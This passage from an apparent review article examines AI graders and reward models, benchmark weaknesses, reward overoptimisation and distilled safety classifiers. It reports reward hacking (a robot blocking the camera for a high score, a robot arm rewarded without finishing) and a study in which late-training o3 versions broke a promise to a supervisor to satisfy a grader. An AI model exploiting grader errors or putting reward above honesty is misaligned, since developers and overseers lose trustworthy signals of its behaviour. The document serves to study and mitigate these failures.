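The robot trials are the strongest evidence for the student, because they don't depend on the approved labels. Over both tasks, the robot succeeded in 26 of 40 trials after training with the student and 11 of 40 after training with Gemini, a difference too large to be explained by chance in the trials. It succeeded in 33 of 40 after training with the person's reward. That lead over the student could be due to chance, but there were too few trials to show that the student is as good as a person.

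Some of Gemini's mistakes would be obvious to anyone watching. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slid off to one side and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. When the researchers asked it to describe the failed attempt, it wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and pulled. They suggest that it described what usually happens in such videos instead of what happened in this one.

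A grader's benchmark score can also depend on how the test is run. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average error of 1.11 for the same 8-billion-parameter student on the same benchmark, compared with 0.665 in the original paper. Weighting examples equally, rather than sources, would raise the original figure only to about 0.7, so most of the gap must come from something else, such as the prompt, the choice of video frames or the examples used.

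Kwok and colleagues also tested graders on 500 pairs of videos from the benchmark. The student picked the better attempt in 81.4% of pairs. A general VLM with no training for the task did so in 70.8% of pairs when it gave each video a single whole-number score. Its accuracy rose to 87.4% when the researchers averaged over the probabilities it gave to 20 possible scores and repeated this eight times.

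Averaging helps partly because it avoids ties. In one example, a model compared a correct and an incorrect attempt at a coding task 100 times. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, it rated the correct attempt higher 12 times and gave both attempts the same score 88 times. With averaged probabilities on the same scale, it was right 69 times and wrong 31 times. Accuracy therefore rises from 12% to 69% if a tie counts as a miss, but only from 56% to 69% if it counts as half a point. Two papers that treat ties differently can report very different accuracies for the same grader.

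### Ranking and level can come apart

A grader can rank attempts correctly and still score them all too high, which matters when an alarm goes off at a fixed score.

*CogEvol* (2026), a report on models that generate interactive lesson pages, tests a grader that combines a vision-language model's scores for a page with checks by software that operates the page's controls. People who had not seen the grader's scores rated 128 pages from 0 to 5. The rank correlation between the grader's scores and the human ratings was 0.749, where 1 would mean identical order. But with both scales converted to run from 0 to 1, the grader's average was 0.54 and the human average was 0.25. If the pass mark were 0.5, a page with the grader's average score would pass, even though the human average is only half that mark.

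The report attributes the gap to the rater's greater use of the low end of the scale. That may be right, but the ratings seem to come from one person, so they can't show whether the grader is lenient or the rater is harsh. The correlation also needs some caution, because half the pages came from a small, weak model and half from a much larger one, and telling the two apart may be easy. Training compares pages that one model wrote for one prompt, and the grader may agree with people less often about those.

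The level of the scores also depends on the wording of the prompt. Under the team's earlier prompts, the VLM gave the larger model's pages an average of 4.88 out of 5 for scientific correctness, and 91% of them got full marks. New prompts that described what each grade meant lowered the average to 3.54. The full grader's rank correlation with the human ratings rose only from 0.711 to 0.749.

The grader gave zero to 18 of the 128 pages because they didn't respond to input, even though they displayed properly. The human rater gave 13 of those pages some credit for what was on the screen. The team intended the grader to be stricter here, to avoid rewarding a model for pages that don't work. A low agreement figure can therefore include disagreements that the developer wants.

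### What the public benchmarks measure

Two widely used benchmarks test graders on written answers to questions about images. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 pairs of answers. Of these, 749 test whether a grader detects hallucinations (descriptions of things that aren't in the picture), 318 test reasoning and 183 answer general requests.

For the hallucination and general pairs, the researchers kept only those that four small VLMs all misjudged, then removed ambiguous ones by hand. As expected, one of the four, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored well below chance on the finished benchmark, at 28%. The benchmark therefore measures a grader's accuracy on pairs selected for difficulty, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs would be higher.

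GPT-4o drafted the labels for the reasoning pairs, with written reasons, and the researchers then reviewed them, which carries the same risk of anchoring as the robot test. GPT-4o scored highest on this part, with 70.5% against Gemini 1.5 Pro's 64.2%, although Gemini led on the other two parts. GPT-4o may have been better at reasoning, but the test can't rule out that drafting the labels gave it an advantage.

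Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) took more care over the human labels in *Multimodal RewardBench*. Their 5,211 response pairs cover correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images. Where there was no answer key, three people judged each example. All three agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time at first, and 75% after the researchers told them to focus on major errors and omissions. Average agreement between two people therefore rose from 74% to 83%, since one of the three possible pairs of people still agrees when they split two to one on a yes-or-no question.

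That figure is a useful human comparison, but it applies to a narrower question than the original one because the annotators had stopped counting minor faults. The researchers also dropped comparisons on which the three judges gave three different answers or mostly saw no difference, so a grader faces only the clearer cases. The safety section tests whether a grader recognises hateful memes and whether it prefers "unclear" to "rich" or "poor" as an answer about a stranger's photograph, which has little to do with dangerous behaviour.

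When the benchmarks came out, the best models scored 67% on the first and 72% on the second. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) reported 72.4% and 73.3% for a grader built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 73.3% figure leaves out the memes, which the benchmark's makers couldn't release. The leading general models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

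### Equal scores, different graders

Li, Fan and colleagues trained their graders without any preference labels. They took captions from the web and changed a detail, such as the colour of a fence, and the graders learned to score the original caption above the altered one. They trained only a small final layer of the vision-language model.

They trained two graders on different parts of this data, one on the changes that CLIP, the older image-matching model, found easiest to detect and the other on those it found hardest. The two were nearly tied, at 59.7% and 60.3%, on the categories of Multimodal RewardBench that this training could affect. But on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, one scored 72.0% and the other 78.4%. On its reasoning pairs, the grader that did worse on hallucinations did better, scoring 63.4% against 56.8%. A developer who chose between them by their Multimodal RewardBench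 scores would be choosing almost at random which kind of error the grader overlooks.

A benchmark score can also depend on something irrelevant. In the section with the photographs of strangers, a 2-billion-parameter version of the grader scored 99.8% and an 8-billion-parameter version scored 18.7%. The researchers traced the gap to the two versions' opposite preferences about answer length, which happens to correlate with the right answer in this section.

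Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that this problem is widespread in text. Their simple predictors, which used only surface features of the answers, reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. For MT-Bench, a dataset of human votes, the figure was 67.4%. A grader that agrees with 70% of those votes is therefore only slightly better than a predictor that ignores what the answers mean.

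The same researchers also tested seven language-model judges on pairs of scientific claims that differed by a small edit. When the edit changed only the style, the judges gave the same verdict 94.5% of the time. When human annotators had confirmed that the edit made the claim broader or more certain than the evidence allowed, the judges changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time. A developer could test a robot grader in the same way, using pairs of nearly identical clips in which the gripper releases the toy in one but not the other.

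Evidence conflicts on whether a higher benchmark score makes a grader more useful. Li, Wei and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between a model's accuracy on their benchmark and the results of using that model to pick the best of several answers to exam questions. The questions came from MMMU-Pro, which also supplied some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs, so the two tests overlap.

Li, Fan and colleagues found no such relationship for their graders across captioning and question-answering tasks. They then retrained a grader on answers from the models whose outputs it would choose between, labelled right or wrong by automatic checks. Picking captions with this grader reduced the share that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 percentage points, while the earlier graders brought no improvement. Yet the retrained grader was less accurate on VL-RewardBench, scoring 61.5% compared with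 66.9% and 68.2% for the earlier ones. The caption result favours the retrained grader because the same kind of check supplied its caption labels and measured the outcome. Even so, a developer probably learns more from a few hundred human judgements of their own system's behaviour than from a public ranking.

### Agreement among AI judges

Because human judgements are expensive, a second AI model, or a panel of several, is sometimes used to confirm the grader's verdicts, but agreement between models is weaker evidence when they make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on 0.8% of questions, and a unanimous verdict will be wrong about 1.5% of the time. If half of each judge's errors instead fall on the same 10% of questions, and the rest are independent, a unanimous verdict will be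 wrong about 14% of the time, even though each judge is still right 80% of the time.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, measured this overlap for 18 language models from six families. Models naturally fail together on hard questions, so the researchers first estimated how often each model fails at a given level of difficulty. If two models each fail on 10% of questions at the same level and their errors are independent, both should fail on 1%. The researchers counted the joint failures beyond the expected number, giving more weight to easy questions, and separately checked how often two models chose the same wrong answer.

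Many pairs of models shared more errors than chance would explain. The overlap was strong within some families, such as Meta's Llama models, but it also appeared among recent models from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Choosing judges from different developers therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. The study doesn't establish the cause, though overlapping training data is an obvious candidate.

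A judge's approval of a model's answers also tended to be less reliable, compared with its approvals in general, the more its errors overlapped with that model's. The correlation was about 0.51 on multiple-choice questions and 0.45 on a set of maths problems. All of these tests used text, so the size of the effect for judges of robot videos is unknown.

Correcting for the judges' overlapping errors didn't help much. With three judges, a majority vote was right 84.7% of the time. Giving the more accurate judges more weight raised this to 88.1%, and also giving less weight to judges with overlapping errors raised it only to 88.2%. Disagreement between judges is easier to use, because when two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one must be wrong. A developer can send those examples to people, knowing that each one will reveal an error in one of the models.

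## What happens when an agent is trained against the grader

A test of a grader uses a fixed set of examples, but during training the agent changes its behaviour to get higher scores, so it produces more of whatever the grader overrates. If the grader overrates a behaviour that is rare in the test, the error has little effect on the test result, but training can make that behaviour the agent's usual one.

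Suppose a robot is learning to open a drawer, and its first attempts fall into four groups:

| Behaviour | Share of first attempts | True value | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer stays shut | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Drawer half open | 30% | 5 | 5 |
| Drawer fully open | 9% | 10 | 10 |
| Drawer shut, arm blocking the camera | 1% | 0 | 12 |

The grader scores 99% of these attempts correctly and puts fewer than 1% of random pairs in the wrong order. Suppose the developer has the robot make several attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n selection.

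| Attempts made | Chosen attempt blocks the camera | Average score of chosen attempt | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10% | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 63% | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| 300 | 95% | 11.9 | 0.5 |

Choosing from 10 attempts triples the true value, but choosing from 300 gives a worse result than taking one at random. This is overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Reinforcement learning can produce the same result more gradually. If the arm blocks the camera by chance and the attempt scores 12, the learning algorithm makes that movement more likely.

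The direction of the grader's error affects what the robot learns. If the grader gave blocked views a score of −12, it would be wrong just as often, but the robot would learn to keep its arm out of the way.

### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

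They measured how far optimisation had gone using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original. This is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become, averaged over the optimised model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. If a model always does something that it originally did 1% of the time, the divergence is at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats. For best-of-n selection it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for 10 attempts and 3.6 for 100.

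With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in the gold model's score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the student and its training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so knowing a safe distance for one method is of little help in choosing one for the other.

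Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then checked that it held for up to 60,000. Larger students and more labels both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, students of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same labels four times didn't help, but using four times as many labels helped substantially.

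Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true quality to answers unlike those in the student's training data. For example, a student may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of the answers it saw, and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random errors alone don't explain the fall. If the student's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, average quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. When the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of quality on average.

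### How far the labels can take an agent

The 2022 study found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, approached the problem from the other side and asked how much improvement a given set of labels could support at all. They proved that

Δ ≤ σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Δ is the gain in average true reward over the original model, and σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers. K is the limit on KL divergence, and M is the number of comparisons. p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt, so it represents how well labels for one prompt carry over to another.

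The bound combines two limits, one of which comes from the divergence. The proof assumes that true rewards are normally distributed and that the original model's choices are unrelated to them. For any positive number t, a standard inequality then limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2. This limit is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The number of labels sets the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so picking an answer outside that set gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the current prompt. Even a perfect grader could do no better than pick the best of those, and the best of n normally distributed values is on average at most σ√(2 ln n) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for picking an unlabelled answer when all the labelled ones are poor.

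If p = 0.01, then with 10,000 labels 2pM is 200 and the ceiling is σ√(2 ln 201), or about 3.3σ. With 100,000 labels it is about 3.9σ, and with a million about 4.5σ, so each of these tenfold increases raises the ceiling by about 0.6σ. Reaching a higher ceiling also takes more optimisation. K has to be at least 5.3 nats with 10,000 labels and 7.6 with 100,000, which for best-of-n means choosing from about 540 and 5,400 answers respectively. Optimisation beyond that point can't raise the ceiling, and it gives the agent more opportunity to exploit the grader's errors.

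To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The students had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For each student, they used best-of-n selection on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average score the 70-billion-parameter model gave at any n. For the smallest student, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow, logarithmic growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The growth pattern stayed much the same when the researchers randomised the labels so that a third of them changed.

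The researchers found each peak by looking at the true scores. A developer who sees only the student's scores can't tell when the peak has passed, because those scores keep rising after it. The formula alone doesn't give a stopping point either, since nobody knows p for a real system.

### When the teacher counts as the truth

Both studies treat the judgement of the labelling model, the teacher, as the truth. They measure how well the student model reproduces that judgement, so their results would look the same even if the teacher were badly wrong. In the drawer example, if the teacher also gave blocked views a score of 12, the "true" value in such an experiment would rise smoothly to 12 while the drawer stayed shut. Gao and colleagues acknowledge as their main limitation that their experiment doesn't cover a second kind of overoptimisation, caused by the difference between the labels and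 what people want.

A simple extension of the formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of that difference. Suppose the teacher's scores and human judgements, each measured in standard deviations, are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. An agent that gains 3.3 on the teacher's scale then gains 0.8 × 3.3, or about 2.6, on the human scale. Ten times as many labels would raise the maximum gain on the human scale to 3.1, and so would keeping the original 10,000 labels but using a teacher with a correlation of 0.96. This calculation is also optimistic, because optimisation produces extreme examples and the calculation assumes that the teacher agrees with people as well on those as on ordinary ones.

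### What people thought of the trained systems

Only human judgement of the trained agent measures both kinds of loss. In an early and still useful study, Lee and colleagues had people compare language models trained with AI labels to those trained with human labels, and both to the model before reinforcement learning.

| Human verdict | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the original model's | 71% | 73% |
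| Helpful answers preferred to the original model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers judged harmless (original model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When people compared the model trained on AI labels directly with the one trained on human labels, they preferred the AI-labelled model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time. Some of the trained models' gain over the original model came from length, as their summaries averaged just over 160 characters and the original's averaged 132. After a statistical correction for length, people preferred the trained models' summaries to the original's 59% of the time with AI labels and 61% with human labels. Most of the apparent lead in quality could therefore be a preference for longer text, but that lead was about the same for both kinds of label.

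The reward model trained on AI labels was less accurate than the one trained on human labels. It matched held-out human preferences 74.2% of the time for summaries, versus 79.3%, and 67.8% of the time for helpfulness, versus 76.0%. Lee and colleagues also trained two graders on AI labels from different prompts, and the less accurate one produced the better summariser. Accuracy predicted performance well across *RoboReward*'s wide range of graders, but a gap of a few points doesn't seem to reliably predict which grader will produce the better agent.

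One possible explanation is that none of these models went far enough to exploit its grader's worst errors. The training penalised KL divergence from the original model. The researchers also took several high-scoring versions from each run, had another language model compare them with the original, read about a dozen examples and kept the best version. Both kinds of summariser still showed small signs of exploitation, often adding stray full stops or spaces at the end, which the researchers removed before people saw the summaries. The results support using AI labels for moderate optimisation when somebody checks the output, but they don't show what happens under much heavier optimisation.

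Lee and colleagues also compared rewards from a small teacher model with rewards from its student. People preferred the summariser trained directly on the teacher's scores to the one trained on the student's scores 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. Part of the difference may be due to the type of label, because the teacher scored summaries from 1 to 10 when it supplied the reward directly but compared summaries when it labelled data for the student.

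Better scores can also bring clear improvement in only some respects. In *WorldReward*, the videos looked clearly better but did not clearly improve at following commands.

### A robot that was paid for failing

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm was trained to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. A vision-language model with 8 billion parameters supplied the reward by judging at every step whether the task was complete. Over five training runs, the reward rose, but the robot never completed the task.

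There was no student in this experiment, so the failure came entirely from the VLM's judgement. The VLM was also inaccurate on clips cut from expert demonstrations, where it declared success in 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg and in only 0.6% of those in which it was. By these figures, an unfinished attempt was about nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one.

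Demo2Reward addresses this by rewriting the VLM's instructions before training starts. A second VLM uses a few correctly labelled demonstrations and the first VLM's mistakes to generate clearer instructions, and the method keeps any that score better. The score gives 100 times as much weight to avoiding false positives as to recognising successes. On a task of moving a can, the VLM with the original instructions recognised every success but also passed 26.1% of the unfinished clips. With the new instructions, it passed none of the unfinished clips but recognised only 68.8% of the successes. The robot learned much better with the new instructions. An agent still has a reason to succeed if only two in three successes are rewarded, but it may never learn to finish the task if it can earn a reward without doing so.

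The false positive rate of zero comes from the same three demonstrations that the software used to choose the instructions. Expert demonstrations contain few of the odd failures a robot produces while learning, so the new instructions may have gaps that the demonstrations don't reveal. Some of the instructions also depend on accidental cues. For pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the VLM had to look for a small green dot near the spout, which a real kitchen wouldn't have.

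In the same study, the 8-billion-parameter *RoboReward* student failed to train robots to meaningful success on four simulated tasks, although it had worked well on a real arm in its developers' tests. The simulated robots got a reward only at the end of each attempt, which makes learning harder, but agents that received the true reward under the same conditions succeeded around 60% to 80% of the time. A grader that trains one robot successfully may therefore be of little use for training another.

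### Agents that learn what the grader wants

The simulated arm repeated whatever had earned a reward, without needing any idea of what a grader is. A capable language model can also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model does the same things as a well-behaved one, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

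Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on what the grader rewards or on what their developers want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the second, the two preferences were swapped. If a model acts only on what its developers want, the copy trained on the first set should be more honest than the copy trained on the second.

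In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its coding task without it. This is how often each version broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On average across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely during training to side with the grader on questions of style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Its preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents.

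These results come from a single training run, and the size of the trend varied from test to test. The invented documents described automatic graders for tasks with checkable results, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a reward model trained on a teacher's labels. The mechanism should still worry anyone who uses such a reward model, because a model that guesses what its grader overrates can try that first, whereas the robot arm has to block the camera by accident before the learning algorithm can reinforce it. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might not hold once models could manipulate the grader deliberately, which the models they studied were too weak to do.

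### Combining several graders

A common defence is to train several students and combine their scores, hoping that if one scores a bad answer too highly, the others won't. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five students on the same labels from a gold model, with a different random seed for each. They combined the scores by taking either the lowest or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, neither method showed any overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, both methods also needed a small penalty on KL divergence to prevent overoptimisation. A single student needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the results.

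The wrong labels in that experiment were random, and the gold model counted as the truth. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human labels and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Combining graders with different pretraining worked better than combining graders that differed only in their final training, but the combined graders still had some errors in common. Models trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers, and those trained for good summaries wrote summaries that were too long.

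Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much these common errors matter. Suppose J graders each have an error with variance s², and the average correlation between their errors is c. The variance of the averaged error is

s² (1/J + c(J − 1)/J)

If each grader's error has variance s², averaging five graders' scores gives an error variance of 0.2s² when their errors are unrelated and 0.6s² when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders couldn't bring the variance below 0.5s². If the errors are normally distributed and the agent picks the best-scoring of n candidates, the score overstates the quality of its pick by at most √(2v ln n) on average, where v is the variance of the averaged error. This limit leaves out any error that affects every answer to a prompt equally, since such an error can't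 change which answer is picked. With s = 1 and 100 candidates, the limit is 3.0 for a single grader, 1.4 for five graders with unrelated errors and 2.4 for five with a correlation of 0.5.

Five reward models trained on the same teacher's labels all learn that teacher's mistakes. If the teacher gives blocked views a score of 12, all five will tend to do the same. If they do, the average and the lowest score are both 12, and there is no disagreement to penalise. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the model trained against it converges on whatever is best according to the biased average. Afrin and Shihab prove that the graders' scores alone can't reveal a shared error, just as labels alone can't reveal a bias that every annotator shares.

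An ensemble of students therefore protects against errors in copying the teacher, but hardly at all against the teacher's own bias. Using several different teachers should help more, but only where their errors differ.

### Limiting how far the agent moves

Another defence is to penalise KL divergence, so that the agent stays close to its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked much like stopping the training early. The penalty limited how far the agent moved from the original model, but it didn't change the gold score at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

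A limit on divergence protects best against exploits that the original agent would almost never have found. An agent that always does something it originally did once in a million attempts has diverged by at least 13.8 nats, which a sensible limit would rule out. But the robot blocked the camera in 1% of its first attempts, so a robot that always blocks it can have diverged by as little as 4.6 nats. With 10,000 labels and p = 0.01, the formula of Aouad and colleagues would justify a limit of 5.3 nats, which would let the robot block the camera every time. Their formula covers what a student can learn from its labels and assumes that the labels reflect true quality. If the teacher overrates something the agent already does fairly often, only a very strict limit will help, and that limit will also prevent most of the useful learning.

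### Labelling the agent's new behaviour

Once the agent has changed, a developer can collect new examples of its behaviour, have them labelled and retrain the grader. Gao and colleagues estimate from their reinforcement learning curve that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new grader for each, adds βd ln k to the final gain. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a later simulation that also used a gold model as the truth, found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

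How much new labels help depends on whether the teacher makes the same mistake as the student. Suppose the student rewards the robot for opening a drawer that is still shut, because the arm blocks the view. The trained robot now produces many of these blocked views. If the teacher labels them correctly, and the student erred only because it had seen so few, the next student stops rewarding them. If the teacher also labels the drawer as open, each round adds more wrong labels for the behaviour that exploits the error.

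Human labels can break this cycle, and a small number may be enough. Only 1% of the robot's first attempts block the camera, so a person who watched 10 of them would have about a 10% chance of seeing one that does. Among attempts chosen as the best of 100, 63% block the camera, and a person who watched 10 would almost certainly see several. When attempts are chosen as the best of only 10, the average true value is still close to its peak, but a person who watched 30 would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that blocks the camera. A developer with a small budget for human judgement will therefore usually find exploitation sooner by checking the latest agent's highest-scoring behaviour than by checking a random sample of the original training data.

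## Grading harmful text with distilled classifiers

Whether a text counts as harmful depends on the definition used. Developers usually set out their definition in a written policy, have a large model label many examples according to it, and train a small model on those labels. The small model may be a classifier that flags individual prompts or responses, or a reward model used to train an assistant to be harmless. Because most ordinary text is harmless, even a classifier with low error rates can flag more harmless texts than harmful ones.

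### From a written policy to labels

In Constitutional AI, the 2022 method from the first section, the policy was a set of 16 short principles. For each comparison, the software picked one at random and showed it to the labelling model with a conversation and two possible responses, A and B. One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The model's probabilities for the two letters became a soft label. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones, and that using many principles made the reward model more robust than using a single one.

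They also had the model reason in writing before it answered. By the end of its reasoning, the model had usually settled on one response, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting every probability to between 40% and 60% made this less of a problem. By the formula in the first section, this limit caps the target gap between two responses' scores at 0.41, however harmful one of them is. With too much training, the assistants still became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. This is the kind of overoptimisation described in the previous section.

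*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used AI to construct the pairs of answers as well. GPT-4 looked for harmful answers among an assistant's responses to 14,000 prompts, and the assistant rewrote about 1,000 of the harmful answers to be harmless. Each rewrite counted as better than the original, so no judge had to compare the two.

Newer systems generate whole datasets from a written policy. For Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a model without refusal training wrote queries for each category of a constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to each query. Another model filtered out accidental refusals, and translation and paraphrasing added variety. Anthropic then fine-tuned language models on this data. One checks prompts, and another rates a response token by token as the assistant writes it.

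Astroware AI took a similar approach for an open classifier, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). Its constitution has 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories, and its dataset has about 1.26 million prompts. For each harmful subcategory, the pipeline also generates harmless prompts that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the purpose, so that the classifier can't succeed by spotting alarming words. Averaged over seven public benchmarks, the smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The company attributes most of the misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks. It may be right, but reviewing only the classifier's failures can only raise its score, as with the LinkedIn labels discussed earlier.

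In these pipelines, the label comes from the instruction given to the generating model. If that model is asked for a harmful request and writes a harmless one, the classifier learns from a wrong label. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 checked for this by grading every generated dialogue on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether it broke the policy. The generating model had also been told to avoid grey areas, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the cases where labels would help a classifier most.

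### What the student loses

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) set out to build a safety classifier that could run on an ordinary processor. They compared several candidate teachers and chose Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. It took about eight hours to sort roughly 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets into "safe" or one of seven categories of harm. They kept its labels out of the test set so they could measure the gap between the teacher and the classifier distilled from it.

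The researchers corrected two gaps in the teacher's labels before training. One was personal information, which the teacher often missed, so they added that label to 1,711 prompts designed to contain it. They then trained six students, ranging from a simple statistical model of word and letter patterns to a language model with half a billion parameters. The test set had 5,761 harmful prompts and 600 harmless ones.

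| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (student) | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT (student) | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% |

The Qwen student caught 163 fewer harmful prompts than its teacher, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It also raised six fewer false alarms, which could easily be chance. A model with a higher threshold for flagging prompts would show the same pattern, and DistilBERT shows the reverse. The students may therefore distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones almost as well as the teacher, and differ from it mainly in how they trade missed harmful prompts against false alarms. All three models missed roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts.

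Naming the type of harm was harder, and the researchers measured it with macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a category's prompts that the model found with the share of its labels for that category that were right, and macro-F1 is the average F1 across categories. On a balanced set of 1,176 harmful prompts, the teacher scored 0.556 and the Qwen student 0.503, with overlapping margins of error. The word-pattern model scored 0.529, higher than any other student, but it also flagged 25.2% of the harmless prompts, which doesn't affect this score because the test set contains only harmful prompts. Every model did badly on harmful advice, and the researchers blame their definition of the category.

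About two thirds of the training prompts were safe, so the researchers gave the rarer harm categories extra weight. When they trained one of the smallest student models without this weighting, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 48.7% to 26.0%.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers chose the teacher by its score on the same benchmark, which slightly favours the teacher. They also converted the benchmark's original labels to their own seven categories without checking the conversion against human judgement.

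### Apologies, length and style

Wording unrelated to harm can also sway a safety judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models from 2023 and 2024 which of two responses was safer. In one test, the responses were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie, but most of the judges favoured the response with the apology. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic version's win rate was 97 percentage points higher than its loss rate.

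The effect was smaller in a more realistic test with responses from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's responses shifted its win rate by up to 15 points. Making the responses longer without changing their meaning shifted it by less than 2.5 points, so length seems to affect safety judges less than the general graders discussed earlier. The judges agreed with the majority of three trained annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs, but judges with higher agreement weren't reliably less sensitive to apologies. A panel of three judges with opposing biases did better than most single judges but was still affected.

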